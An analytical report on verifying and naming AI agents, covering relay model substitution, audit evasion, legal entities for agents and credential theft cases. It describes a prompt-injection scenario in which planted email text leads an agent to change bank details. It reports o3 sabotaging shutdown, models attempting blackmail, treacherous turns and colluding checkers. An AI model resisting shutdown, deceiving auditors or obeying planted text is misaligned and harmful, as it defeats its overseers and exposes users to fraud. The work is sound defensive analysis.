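For a closed model, the trusted reference is normally the developer's service. These tests can therefore show that a relay's service differs from the developer's, but they can't confirm that the developer is running the weights it describes. A customer who has saved earlier answers can at least test whether the developer's service has changed since then.

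### How a dishonest service can pass

A service can substitute a cheaper model for some requests and use the original for the rest. When Cai and colleagues took a fifth of the answers from a quantised model and the rest from the original, the MMD test flagged the mixture no more often than it would have flagged a service that used only the original.

Newer methods do better, but how much better depends on how similar the two models are. In simulations, Wu and colleagues' questions always exposed a service that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of Claude Haiku 4.5. When the substitute was GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra, they exposed it only 4% of the time. Fang and colleagues could detect diversion with 95% reliability once 15% to 34% of requests went to cheap substitutes, or 22% to 55% to substitutes of the same class.

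An auditor can also estimate what share of requests a relay diverts to a substitute model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe a method called IRIS, in which the auditor requests random digits or strings and counts the answers that would be unusual for the advertised model. Suppose 5% of the genuine model's answers are unusual, and 65% of the substitute's. If 23% of the relay's answers are unusual, it diverts about (23 − 5) / (65 − 5), or 30%, of requests. Without samples from the substitute, the auditor can calculate only a lower bound.

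These limits matter more for the company's payments than for the relay's profits. A relay that diverts 10% of its traffic can save at most about 10% of what it pays for models. But if it assigned each of the 20 sub-agents to the cheap model with a 10% probability, there would be an 88% chance that at least one ran on it.

A more careful cheat would recognise audits and send them to the genuine model. Public benchmarks and questions such as "Which model are you?" are easy to recognise, and 50 repeated requests to pick a colour might be too. Fang and colleagues therefore generate fresh questions that resemble ordinary ones and can be kept private by the auditor. For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to the tools a model chooses instead of the text it writes. The company could send a service requests that look much like its daily work and test whether it picks "pay", "hold" or "ask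 the manager" as often as model B does.

A service could also train a weak model to imitate a stronger model's fingerprint. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite work in which such imitation defeated fingerprinting audits. Keeping the audit questions private makes imitation harder, because the service doesn't know which behaviors to copy, but doesn't rule it out. Attestation does not depend on the model's behavior, so this imitation would not affect it.

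### The same weights under different instructions

System prompts and randomness settings affect a model's answers, so a test may flag a service that runs the right weights. Fang and colleagues tested five honest endpoints under six combinations of prompts and settings. The MMD test wrongly flagged 29 of the 30 cases, and IRIS flagged six. Their own method flagged none and also detected all 60 substitutions, but they chose the test conditions themselves. Miao and colleagues' cheaper test also rejected an unchanged model, GPT-6 Sol, in every audit after they made large changes to its instructions.

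Whether these are false alarms depends on what the identity is supposed to cover. Under a strict reading of the model view, they are false alarms because the weights have not changed. The company might still want the alarm if a relay had secretly inserted instructions for its invoice agents to be brief and never ask questions.

The opposite case is more worrying. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint at all three shadow services that Zhang and colleagues tested, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% at the official service. They suspect the resellers had switched off or limited the model's reasoning to save money. If so, the weights were genuine, and a customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the drop in accuracy.

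A relay can also alter an answer after the genuine model has produced it. Wu and colleagues found no added malicious content in 3,332 responses to harmless programming requests, but four of the 20 relays returned instructions to use a tool when the request had forbidden tool use. If a relay changed the payee in model B's answer to sub-agent 7, a fingerprint test would not flag the model, because the model is genuine. The company would need the model's operator to sign the answer, as in the last step of the attestation scheme.

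For these reasons, a useful record would have to cover more than the weights. The protected software could sign the hash of the weights together with hashes of the system prompt, the settings, the request and the answer. The bank could check this record without seeing the prompt or the weights.

Such a record could also connect a model to a single payment, which statistical tests cannot do. An audit of 250 requests measures a service only during the minutes or hours of the test. If the company audited its relay the day after the false payment and found that the relay diverted 30% of requests, it still could not tell whether sub-agent 7's request had been among them. With a signed record, the company could identify which weights had processed the invoice and run it through them again.

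## The view that agents need lasting identities of their own

The fifth view is that an agent should have its own identity that outlasts any single run, so that it can build up a record and bear the consequences of what it does. This requires a way to decide where one agent ends and another begins. Even if the invented company could prove which weights had processed the false invoice, it would still have to decide which agent had paid it. The company could blame sub-agent 7, which no longer exists, or model B, which many other customers also use, or the whole group of agents that worked on the week's invoices.

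*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A user lets an assistant, Claude 6.1-Agent, speed up a slow home network. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service that runs on GPT-7, and sends small Qwen agents to examine nearby routers, while Amazon's Alexa coordinates. Three months later, two FBI agents say that the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the Qwen agents are gone, and the logs record one routing decision as coming from a version of Claude that nobody recognises. The Claudes could count as one agent, because they began as identical copies, or as 18, because each had its own task and memory.

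The paper distinguishes two problems in this story. Thin identity connects each action to a human principal, much as banking rules connect each account to a known customer. Thick identity sorts the AIs themselves into separate, lasting units with stable and coherent goals. The delegation records described earlier support thin identity. The FBI could use them to find a person, but not to determine how many AI actors that person had set to work.

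### How many agents paid the invoices?

The invoice example gives a different number for each way of counting.

| What counts as one agent | Number of agents | What would change the number |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that acts for one principal | 1 | Work passed to another company's agent |
| Everything that runs on the same weights | 2 (model A and model B) | A relay that secretly sends some requests to a third model |
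| Each instance | 21 (the orchestrator and 20 sub-agents) | A sub-agent that starts helpers of its own |
| Everything that pursues the same goal | 1 if all are trying to get genuine invoices paid; 2 if planted text has turned sub-agent 7; up to 21 if each pursues only its own batch | A change in instructions, or another hijacking |

Good records can supply the first three numbers. The fourth depends on the agents' goals, which researchers can't yet read reliably from the weights. Behaviour is an imperfect guide too, because two instances may act alike for different reasons.

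How the company should count agents depends on what it wants to know. Suppose it has another instance of model B check every payment. The checker is a separate agent if the company counts instances, and it won't have read the planted text unless somebody passes it on. But it shares any fault in the model's weights. It is even less independent if it shares a memory store with the sub-agents it checks, or if the developer trained payers and checkers for a joint reward, which could teach them to cooperate. The company should therefore count contexts to trace planted text, count weights to look for a common fault, and also consider memory and training to judge the risk of collusion.

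*The Pando Problem*, an essay by Jan Kulveit, compares AI systems to an aspen grove in Utah called Pando. Its roughly 47,000 trunks are genetically identical and grow from a single root system. Someone can cut down one trunk and leave the others standing, so each trunk is in a sense an individual, but by some estimates the whole grove is the largest organism on Earth. The essay offers several candidates for the individual in an AI system:

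- one conversation
- all conversations that run on the same weights
- a family of models that keeps its name and character through updates
- a character, which a developer could probably reproduce in a different model by fine-tuning it on enough examples
- a loose collective of similar models from different developers.

The essay does not choose one of these units. Safety researchers usually mean the weights, for example when they ask whether a model could copy itself out of a lab, but the essay warns that treating any of the units as a human-like individual leads to two opposite mistakes. People may overestimate how stable and consistent a single AI's goals are, and they may overlook cooperation between AIs that look separate but resemble each other. Safety schemes that set AIs against one another depend on identifying the players correctly. As an illustration, the essay suggests fencing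 with a toothpick in each hand, which rarely becomes a real fight because one brain controls both.

An AI system may also draw the boundary around itself differently from the people who run it. A person's body, memory and stream of experience normally go together, so people seldom need to ask which of them is the self. An AI system can describe itself as the weights, the conversation or the character, and its choice often follows cues in the prompt. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because some models act to avoid being shut down. As Arbel and colleagues point out, the promise won't have the desired effect if what pursues goals is a conversation or a group of instances.

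Arbel and colleagues cite evidence from Palisade Research, a group that tests whether models resist shutdown. In its initial experiments, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It did so less often when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself", though this change did not affect the other models tested. When the prompt stated that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again, the models that had already resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. This is possible, but a prompt that mentions never running again may also lead a model to imitate stories about machines that fear death.

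### Why the owner's liability may not be enough

For many purposes a company doesn't have to settle these questions, because it can hold a person responsible. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, quoted by Arbel and colleagues, thinks the key question is how the law should allocate rights and duties among human beings. Arbel and colleagues agree that allocating them is necessary, but argue that it will often fail to prevent harm. The principal may be abroad or bankrupt. More importantly, an agent's behaviour depends on its training, its instructions and what it encounters, so even a careful principal may have no practical way to foresee what it will do. The principal could check every decision, but that would remove the reason for using an agent.

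They compare an AI agent to a Walmart employee who commits murder. If the law could punish only Walmart, it would miss the one person who knew of the plan and could have prevented the crime without effort or expense. They conclude that the law should also be able to penalize AI agents directly.

Penalties of this kind have to fall on the right unit. The paper describes identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a case where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. In a second version, both twins are content as long as either one gets what she wants. Anna then confesses to Betty's offences so that Betty can carry on, and the law can deter them only by punishing both. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case, but as one in the second because they share the same goals.

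This case is stronger the more often agents do harm that no person could have prevented with reasonable precautions. The false invoice is a poor example, because requiring the manager's approval for new suppliers would have stopped it. A principal would have far fewer chances to write the right rule beforehand for an agent that runs for months, hires other agents and negotiates its own contracts. Such an agent also needs a lasting identity for ordinary business. If its operator can restore it to an earlier state, it may lose its memory of a promise, so a supplier would want the promise to bind something the operator can't reset.

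### One identifier through changes of model and server

A lasting identity can start with a decentralized identifier (DID), a string that someone creates by generating a pair of keys, without applying to a central authority. Anyone can look up a public document that lists the DID's current keys and the address where its holder can be reached. A verifiable credential is an issuer's signed statement about the holder, for example that an agent runs on model B. When the agent presents the credential, it also signs a new random number from the checker, so an eavesdropper can't reuse an old presentation.

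Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, apply these tools to AI agents. Their system records each agent's DID on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. Every agent has two pairs of keys. The agent signs its daily messages with an operational key, while its controller keeps an administrative key that can change the public document. If the company moved its invoice agent from model B to model C on another company's servers, the process could look like this:

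1. The company keeps the DID and uses the administrative key to enter a new operational key and a new address.
2. An issuer sends the agent a fresh prompt and checks the reply for model C's watermark, a hidden pattern in the text that others can detect but can't feasibly learn to produce.
3. The issuer tries out the agent's tools, runs some standard benchmarks and signs new credentials with the results.
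4. A bank looks up the same DID as before, finds the new key and reads the new credentials.

The model is thus one of the agent's attributes listed in its credentials, and replacing the model doesn't create a new agent. But in Chan and colleagues' scheme, switching models changes the system identifier.

Xu and colleagues tested their system's cost and speed on an Ethereum test network. Registering one agent took 15.37 seconds and would have cost about $0.88 at average prices for the year to November 2025. Authentication took about 6.5 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the blockchain. The full exchange, which also included a short test task and a check that both agents had the same record of their conversation, took about 13.5 seconds whether 1 or 50 pairs of agents were using the system.

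These figures are acceptable for an invoice agent that the company registers once and runs for a year. If the company registered each of its 20,000 daily sub-agents, it would pay $17,600 a day, or about $6.4 million a year, and registration plus one exchange would take 29 of each sub-agent's 90 seconds. The design provides continuity when the model behind a DID is replaced, but the experiments didn't test this. A DID also doesn't settle how to count copies, since two copies that share an operational key would look like one agent.

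*SoulAuth* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins by arguing that an AI system needs an identity only if it must prove who it is repeatedly, remain recognisable when its keys or server change, and have a history of its own. A program that exists for one request, under the identity of a larger application, doesn't qualify. By this test, the invoice agent that the company runs all year could have a lasting identity, which SoulAuth calls an ActorIdentity, but sub-agent 7 probably could not.

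### Lasting identifiers and expiring credentials

An agent can keep a lasting identity while using short-lived credentials, though debates about agent identity sometimes treat the two as alternatives. An employee may have the same staff number for thirty years and a new door code every month. Similarly, an invoice agent that ran continuously for a year could keep one identifier and use 105,120 five-minute certificates, one after another.

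Wang and colleagues distinguish identity continuity, which concerns whether this is still the same actor, from authentication trust continuity, which concerns whether an earlier proof of identity still counts. Their rules would apply to the invoice agent as follows:

| Event | Identifier | Earlier logins | Old records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate expires and the agent gets a new one | Same | The company's rules decide whether they still count | Still name the agent |
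| The company cancels a stolen key | Same | May stop counting | Still name the agent |
| The agent moves to another server | Same | The company checks again under its rules | Still name the agent |
| The company suspends the agent | Same | Count only as far as the suspension allows | Still name the agent |
| The company retires the agent | Nobody may reuse it | No new login is valid | Still name the agent |

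The company can therefore limit the damage from a stolen credential while keeping the agent's history intact. It can also mistakenly do the reverse, giving a new name to each sub-agent that runs for 90 seconds but letting them all share a key that lasts 90 days.

SoulAuth also exists as working software. Version 0.1.0 passed 188 unit tests, 355 integration checks and 61 checks of whether the code follows the design, but it did not meet nine further design checks. An AI could log in without borrowing a human account, but some records of past events still used identifiers meant for human users, so an investigator could not always trace an event to the AI's lasting identity. Wang and colleagues describe the result as "partial conformance". They tested whether the software follows their own design, not whether a lasting identity makes agents easier to hold to account.

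### A company that humans own and AIs run

A key can connect an agent's actions over time, but it doesn't give a victim anything to collect. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose the A-corp (algorithmic corporation), a company that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record.

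When the owners set up an A-corp, they would give the A-corp's private key to an AI manager, and a public registry would hold the matching public key. The manager could issue narrower tokens to other AIs, as in the delegation systems described earlier. A bank would check the signature and the limits, and would not need to know whether it was dealing with the same AI as the day before.

The law would treat every validly signed action as the A-corp's own. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the scope of their job, but an A-corp could not, because the law would not recognise any AI inside it as a separate party.

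Suppose the owners of the invented company move its invoice work into an A-corp with $200,000 of its own. One of the sub-agents wrongly cancels a large order, and the supplier loses money. The supplier can sue the A-corp whose signature is on the cancellation, without finding out which of 20 sub-agents that no longer exist sent it. The A-corp can pay damages of $150,000, but if they come to $500,000, the supplier may be left $300,000 short, because Arbel and colleagues would give the owners limited liability by default. A court could still make the owners pay if they had given the A-corp too little money or used it to hide fraud. Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability partly as a way to encourage people to use A-corps, and they accept that experience may justify stricter rules.

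Under the proposal's signature rule, an action legally counts as an A-corp's only if it carries the A-corp's certificate. A sub-agent that broke into a supplier's records would have no reason to present one, and neither would the agents in the home-network story. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, deceptive agents may present false credentials, and some businesses would prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They therefore propose that agents taking economically significant actions must register, and that businesses must check their credentials or face penalties. These duties would make anonymous business harder, but an agent could still break into a system without presenting a certificate.

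### How property is supposed to produce a single actor

A-corps would provide thin identity fairly directly, since the registry links a signature to the owners. The argument that they would also provide thick identity is longer, and begins with what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis, which holds that any agent needs resources to achieve its goals, whatever they are. The most important resource is computing power, because an AI can't run without it. If an A-corp's money pays for its agents' computing power, a court that takes the money also makes the agents' goals harder to reach.

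The AI manager then has a reason to be careful about whom it trusts. If it gave full control to an AI with other goals, that AI could spend the money on them or commit an offence for which the A-corp would have to pay. The manager would do better to give a new agent narrow permissions and extend them as evidence accumulated that the agent shared its goals. Even an exact copy might be a rival if the manager's goal is what philosophers call indexical, meaning that it refers to the manager itself. A manager that wants to pay the invoices itself cannot share control with its copy, because the copy also wants to be the one that pays them. The two could share control if the manager only wanted the invoices to be paid.

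Managers will sometimes misjudge, but Arbel and colleagues expect selection to correct the results. An A-corp whose agents work against one another would waste money, fall behind competitors and eventually be unable to pay for computing. The surviving A-corps would mostly be those whose controlling AIs shared goals. The legal boundary would then roughly match a real boundary between agents, even though nobody had measured the agents' goals or counted the instances.

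The steps of this argument have very different support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A signature can tie an action to a registered entity | Established technology, which browsers and payment systems use constantly, though no A-corp registry exists |
| Agents pursue aims that no person gave them | Experiments, including simulations in which some models attempted blackmail |
| Agents change their behaviour when the law attaches a cost to it | An interactive simulation that Arbel and colleagues built, and the general observation that agents adapt to obstacles |
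| AI managers share broad control only with AIs that have similar goals | Reasoning, by analogy with the founders of companies |
| Badly organised A-corps fail, and the survivors have coherent goals | Reasoning, by analogy with competition between firms |

The case for thick identity depends mostly on the last two steps, and the analogies behind them are imperfect. Ordinary firms can survive for decades with departments that work against each other, as long as they make money. Human owners might keep funding an A-corp that was useful but badly run, or let it go bankrupt and start another. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding a new A-corp to discourage people from creating too many, but this depends on how high the cost is. Selection also takes time. If the owners replace the manager's model every few months, the A-corp may never face a long test with the same AI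 in charge.

Whether a fine deters the AI manager also depends on who gets to spend the A-corp's money. If the owners take all the profit, a fine only reduces the manager's ability to do its assigned task. That may be enough to deter a manager whose goal is to do the task, but an AI with a private goal has little to lose unless the owners let it spend some of the money on that goal. The paper acknowledges this problem in a footnote and suggests that owners might find it worthwhile to pay their AIs a kind of salary. Most companies would find that much stranger than registering an agent.

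In any case, the penalty could hardly deter sub-agent 7, which would be gone long before a court ruled. The penalty would have to deter the manager, which will need money next month and can restrict what its sub-agents do.

### Three objections to A-corps

One objection is that this view treats software as if it had human feelings. Penalties work on people partly because people fear them, and an AI may have no comparable response. Arbel and colleagues reply that they use words like "want" only to describe behaviour, so a penalty works if it makes an agent's goal harder to reach and the agent changes its plans accordingly. This reply addresses fear and pain, but it still assumes that the agent's goals are stable enough for a penalty to affect. *The Pando Problem* describes AI behaviour as fluid and highly dependent on context, so the stability of an agent's goals is the more serious concern.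 An agent whose goals change from day to day, depending on what it has read, is difficult to deter.

Another concern is the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful goals openly. An A-corp could help the AI reach that point sooner by giving it money and a legal right to use it. Arbel and colleagues respond that misaligned AIs would seek resources anyway, and that it is safer for them to do so where courts can monitor and confiscate what they acquire. A lawful way to gain resources would also make rebellion less attractive, and A-corps that profit from trade would have reason to help stop one that turned rogue.

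Whether A-corps would restrain each other depends on how many separate agents there are. A thousand A-corps with different owners may all have managers that run on the same weights. If those managers share a hidden goal, the thousand registered actors are only one when counted by goals, and if one A-corp rebelled, the others might join it instead of stopping it. The paper suggests that voters could require developers to vary their training methods so that AIs don't all end up with the same goals, but it offers this as a remedy for concentrated power, not for treacherous turns.

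Successful A-corps might also come to own much of the economy and gradually leave people with little influence. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the gains from automation may go to the few companies that develop AI. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, limit their size or keep them out of critical sectors. This is a fair answer on inequality, because a registered company is easier to tax than an anonymous group of agents. It is less reassuring about political power, because it assumes that elected governments could still impose such rules on very wealthy A-corps and their owners.

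### Argentina's bill for automated companies

Argentina's government has proposed something similar. On 29 May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to create "automated companies" run by AI agents, which Arbel and colleagues discuss in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that the bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, so the headline of PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) slightly overstates the proposal. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Argentina, nella riforma Milei società gestite dall'AI con responsabilità limitata* (2026) describes companies with limited liability and tax advantages. This is compatible with Stanciuc's report if the limit on liability protects investors but not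 the promoter.

Under Article 14 of the bill, an automated company would have to declare its automation in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It would also have to pay from its own assets for harm that its AI agents cause. Arbel and colleagues support the liability rule but call the naming requirement "a label, not a leash". The bill does not create a registry of keys or require disclosure of the owners, so a victim may be unable to find out whose agents caused the harm. However, a victim who did identify the company could collect more from a promoter with unlimited liability than from the owners of an A-corp.

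The historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked the plan, arguing that legal personality would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues reply that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration and revocable credentials would make them easier to control. But they say the bill provides neither, so their reply supports A-corps more than the Argentine plan.

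The plan was still a bill in early October 2026, so there is no record yet of how a company of this kind behaves or how a court would treat one. *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación” en inteligencia artificial* (Culshaw, 2026) reported on 28 September that technology analysts were calling the plan a leap into the void. *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (Abel, 2026) said on 2 October that it reflected some political leaders' and very rich people's fascination with technology more than a real business prospect.

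### When every part has been replaced

Suppose the invoice agent pays 365,000 invoices in its first year and makes very few mistakes. The company then moves it to a new model, rewrites its instructions and clears its memory. Its DID, its ActorIdentity and its A-corp can all stay the same. Whether it is still the same agent is a version of the Ship of Theseus puzzle, in which a crew replaces a ship's planks one by one until none of the originals is left. Arbel and colleagues accept that psychological continuity doesn't settle how much an agent can change and still survive. The A-corp approach avoids the question by treating survival as a legal fact.

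A lasting identity works well for debts and promises. A company still owes its suppliers after every employee has left, and letting the invoice agent escape a claim by changing its model would create a serious loophole. The same continuity is misleading if a bank uses the agent's record to predict what it will do next. The 365,000 payments show how the old model behaved with its old instructions and memory, but the new combination hasn't paid any invoices yet.

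A lasting record would therefore need to show which model, instructions and memory the agent was using at each point. AgentDID's credentials already identify the model. A bank could then hold the agent's owners to last year's contracts and still set a low payment limit until the new version had its own track record.

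## Whether agent identities withstand theft, forgery and hijacking

A bank that bases an agent's payment limit on its record has to assume that whoever presents the record also earned it. An attacker can steal the agent's credential, use its name without permission, take over the genuine agent, or drop a bad record and start again under a new name. A defence against one of these attacks often doesn't stop another, and none of the five views deals well with all four.

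### Stolen tokens: the Salesloft Drift case

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. It held OAuth tokens that connected it to its customers' other systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep sales contacts and support tickets. Salesloft, which makes Drift, reported in its *Trust Center* that an intruder had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, reported for Google that the intruder used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

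The tokens worked for anyone who held them, so Salesforce accepted the intruder's requests as Drift's own. The intruder did not have to trick Drift's language model or find a flaw in Salesforce.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a timeline of the theft from its Salesforce system. The intruder first logged in at 22:14 on 12 August, spent several days working out what the system contained, and on 17 August copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. Salesloft cancelled the tokens on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August. The copied text included 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which customers sometimes paste into support requests. Cloudflare saw no misuse of these tokens and replaced them all. Larsen and colleagues think the intruder mainly wanted credentials like these, which could open further systems.

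Okta and Zscaler, two security companies, both used Drift, but only Zscaler lost customer data. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that an attempt to use its stolen token failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses. Zscaler had no such restriction. Its security chief told CyberScoop (*Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*) that the company had stopped using Drift in July, but the token still worked because Zscaler did not plan to retire it until the end of August.

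### What better credentials would have changed

If Drift's access tokens had lasted five minutes, the intruder who logged in to Cloudflare's system on 12 August would have lost access by 22:19, four and a half days before the export. A better prepared thief might still have succeeded, because the export took less than five minutes. A five-minute token stolen at a random moment has a 33% chance of having at least 3 minutes and 22 seconds left.

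Short token lifetimes alone would not have stopped the intruder, who had also stolen refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. A thief with a refresh token can keep renewing even a five-minute access token until someone cancels the connection. The workload view avoids this problem because a program doesn't need a stored secret to get its next certificate.

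Proof of possession would have made the copied tokens useless on their own. *RFC 9449*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, defines an internet standard for this, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), in which the program signs a new proof for every request, as with the proof tokens described earlier.

Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that DPoP could have avoided the central problem in the Drift case. Okta sells products that support DPoP, but his argument is sound if the intruder could not also have taken the private keys. That is uncertain, because the intruder was inside Drift's cloud environment and, according to Salesloft, also took secrets stored in the settings of running programs. Those secrets would have included any private keys stored there.

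Drift could have kept its keys in a hardware module that never releases them. According to Fett and colleagues, an attacker who controls the program can still have it sign requests while it is online. The attacker can also prepare proofs dated in the future and use them later from elsewhere, unless the service requires each proof to contain an unpredictable value that it recently issued. With both the hardware module and this check, the attacker would have had to keep working through Drift's own systems, where Salesloft might have noticed.

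DPoP also signs less of the request than the HTTP Message Signatures described earlier. Its signature doesn't cover the content, so someone able to alter a payment request in transit could change the amount without invalidating the proof.

Okta's address restriction is a cruder way to tie a token to its rightful user, and it worked. But Bradbury said setting up such restrictions can take days or weeks of testing, and Okta points out that many online services don't offer them. They also don't stop a thief who sends requests from the approved addresses.

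### How common static keys are

Many agents have weaker protection than Drift's tokens did. Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent tools, such as searching a mailbox or querying a database, and it often needs its own credentials for the services behind those tools.

The security company Astrix made the first widely quoted count of these credentials. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, collected 5,205 open-source repositories, about 30% of which did not contain a real MCP server. A language model then read each project's README, the introductory page for users, and classified the credentials it mentioned. About 53% of the servers relied on static API keys or access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. The model could not classify the credentials of another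 26.4%, so the true share of static keys may be considerably higher. Because the study relied on documentation, it can't show how many people run each server or what credentials they actually use.

Two later studies examined running servers instead. *A First Measurement Study* looked at which clients servers let in, whereas Skverer mostly counted the credentials that servers use to reach other services, so the figures don't show a trend.

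| Study | What it examined | No authentication | Static key or token | OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer | README files of open-source servers | 12% mention no credentials | 53% | 8.5% |
| *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) | 7,973 live remote servers | 40.55% | 29% | 30.45% |
| *Exposed by Design* (2026) | 414 servers open to the internet | 91.8% together with static keys | Included at left | 8.2% |

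Among the live servers in the second row that required a credential, 49% used a static key or token. The last two rows also differ widely on OAuth, which suggests that the result depends heavily on how researchers find their servers. But both studies found many servers where an attacker would not need to steal a credential. Among 640 servers, *Exposed by Design* counted 687 tools for running operating-system commands that were available without authentication.

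Credentials that expire can be nearly as bad as those that don't. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) reports that the foundation's members had seen companies store four-month tokens for their agents to use. It recommends that most agents' tokens expire within minutes.

### Forged names in web traffic

A forger doesn't need to steal a credential if a server accepts a name as proof of identity. GreyNoise, a company that records automated scanning of the internet, found one group of scanners posing as the crawlers of well-known AI companies between 28 July and 23 August 2026. The scanners used six names belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity from the same 824 network addresses, none of which was in the ranges the companies publish. They were looking for files that contain passwords and keys.

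Impostors posing as ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, used an identifying string that matched the real one character for character, so no rule based only on that string could tell them apart. Impostors also used the name "Google-Extended", which website owners put in robots.txt to opt out of AI training. No Google crawler identifies itself by that name, so all 263,849 visits that used it were certainly fake.

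Estimates of how often bots are impersonated vary. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report*, from a company that sells protection against bots, counted 16.4 million requests in February 2026 that falsely claimed to come from one of Meta's crawlers and 7.9 million that claimed to be ChatGPT fetching a page for a user. These were small shares of the total, and even PerplexityBot, which had the highest rate, had nearly 2.4% false requests under its name. But a site owner who checked the logs of a small website for Search Engine Journal found that most visits under the names of known bots were fake.

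Both can be true, because scanners may visit small sites about as often as large ones, while genuine crawlers visit large ones more. If a scanner sends 100 false requests to every site, they make up 0.01% of the total at a site with a million genuine crawler visits, but 67% at a site with 50.

Checking the sender's address against the published list would have exposed all of GreyNoise's forgeries. This check works for crawlers that run from their owner's data centres, but not for most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied, which lacked the published addresses and identifying strings a site would need. Web Bot Auth covers more of these cases because a signed request can come from any address, but the site has to refuse unsigned requests that use the agent's name. Even then, the site could not tell from a valid signature that a relay had swapped the model behind the agent.

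Few websites seem to check whether an agent is what it claims to be. DataDome sent requests under false agent names to about 700,000 of the most visited websites, and most returned the page as usual.

### A genuine agent that does the wrong thing

Suppose the invented company has a mail agent that reads suppliers' emails and a records agent that keeps the suppliers' bank details up to date. The mail agent has no right to change those details. It reads an email that appears to come from a long-standing supplier but contains text planted by an attacker, and it then asks the records agent to enter a new account number. The records agent confirms that the request comes from another of the company's agents and makes the change under its own authority. The next morning, sub-agent 7 pays a genuine $8,000 invoice from that supplier, and the money goes to the attacker.

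If the company had adopted all five views, the payment service could have made these checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the certificate belong to an approved invoice agent? | Yes |
| Did the finance manager allow payments of up to $10,000 to suppliers on file? | Yes |
| Is the instance's ID genuine and bound to this request? | Yes |
| Do the attested weights match model B's published hash? | Yes |
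| Is this the lasting agent with a year of good payments behind it? | Yes |
| Did the company want to send money to this account? | No |

The records agent is a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. It checked the mail agent's identity, but not whether that agent was entitled to what it asked for.

The delegation view's remedy, which the OpenID Foundation recommends, is for every hand-over between agents to preserve the origin of the request and narrow the permissions. The records agent would then require a token that allows changes to bank details, and would refuse the mail agent's request because it has no such token. According to the OpenID Foundation, current systems often protect only the connection between two agents and pass on no proof of who started the request. An attacker who takes over one agent in the chain can then impersonate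 others.

Inspecting the requester's token fails if a single agent both reads the mail and edits suppliers' bank details, because text planted in an email has no token to inspect and the agent's own credentials are genuine. The company would do better to separate the two jobs, or to require a call to the phone number already on file for the supplier before any change of bank details.

Tools can mislead an agent in a similar way. The OpenID Foundation describes MCP servers that offer something harmless, such as a random fact of the day, then change their behaviour after a user approves them. In demonstrations by the security company Invariant Labs, such tools extracted private keys and configuration files from two popular AI applications. A server can keep the same name and certificate, so authentication would not reveal the change. A company using the tool could store a hash of the tool's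 description when approving it and require new approval if the hash changes, but this would miss a tool whose behaviour changes while its description stays the same.

A hijacked agent can also make theft easier. MCP's elicitation feature lets an agent ask its user for more information during a task, and NIST warns that someone could use it to ask for a password. The protocol's documentation advises against requesting sensitive information this way, but a user may well answer an ordinary question from a familiar agent.

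### One operator with many names

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, drew wide attention in early 2026. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found its main database open to the internet. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the database exposed keys an attacker could have used to impersonate any agent on the platform. Moltbook's team secured the data within hours of Wiz's warning, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

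The database also showed that about 1.5 million agent accounts belonged to only 17,000 human owners, or about 88 each, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*. Wiz's Gal Nagli, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More*, said anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop. In a blog post reported by Fortune (2026), Nagli also wrote that the platform could not check whether an agent was an AI or "just a human with a script". The number of accounts sharing an opinion was therefore a poor measure of its popularity.

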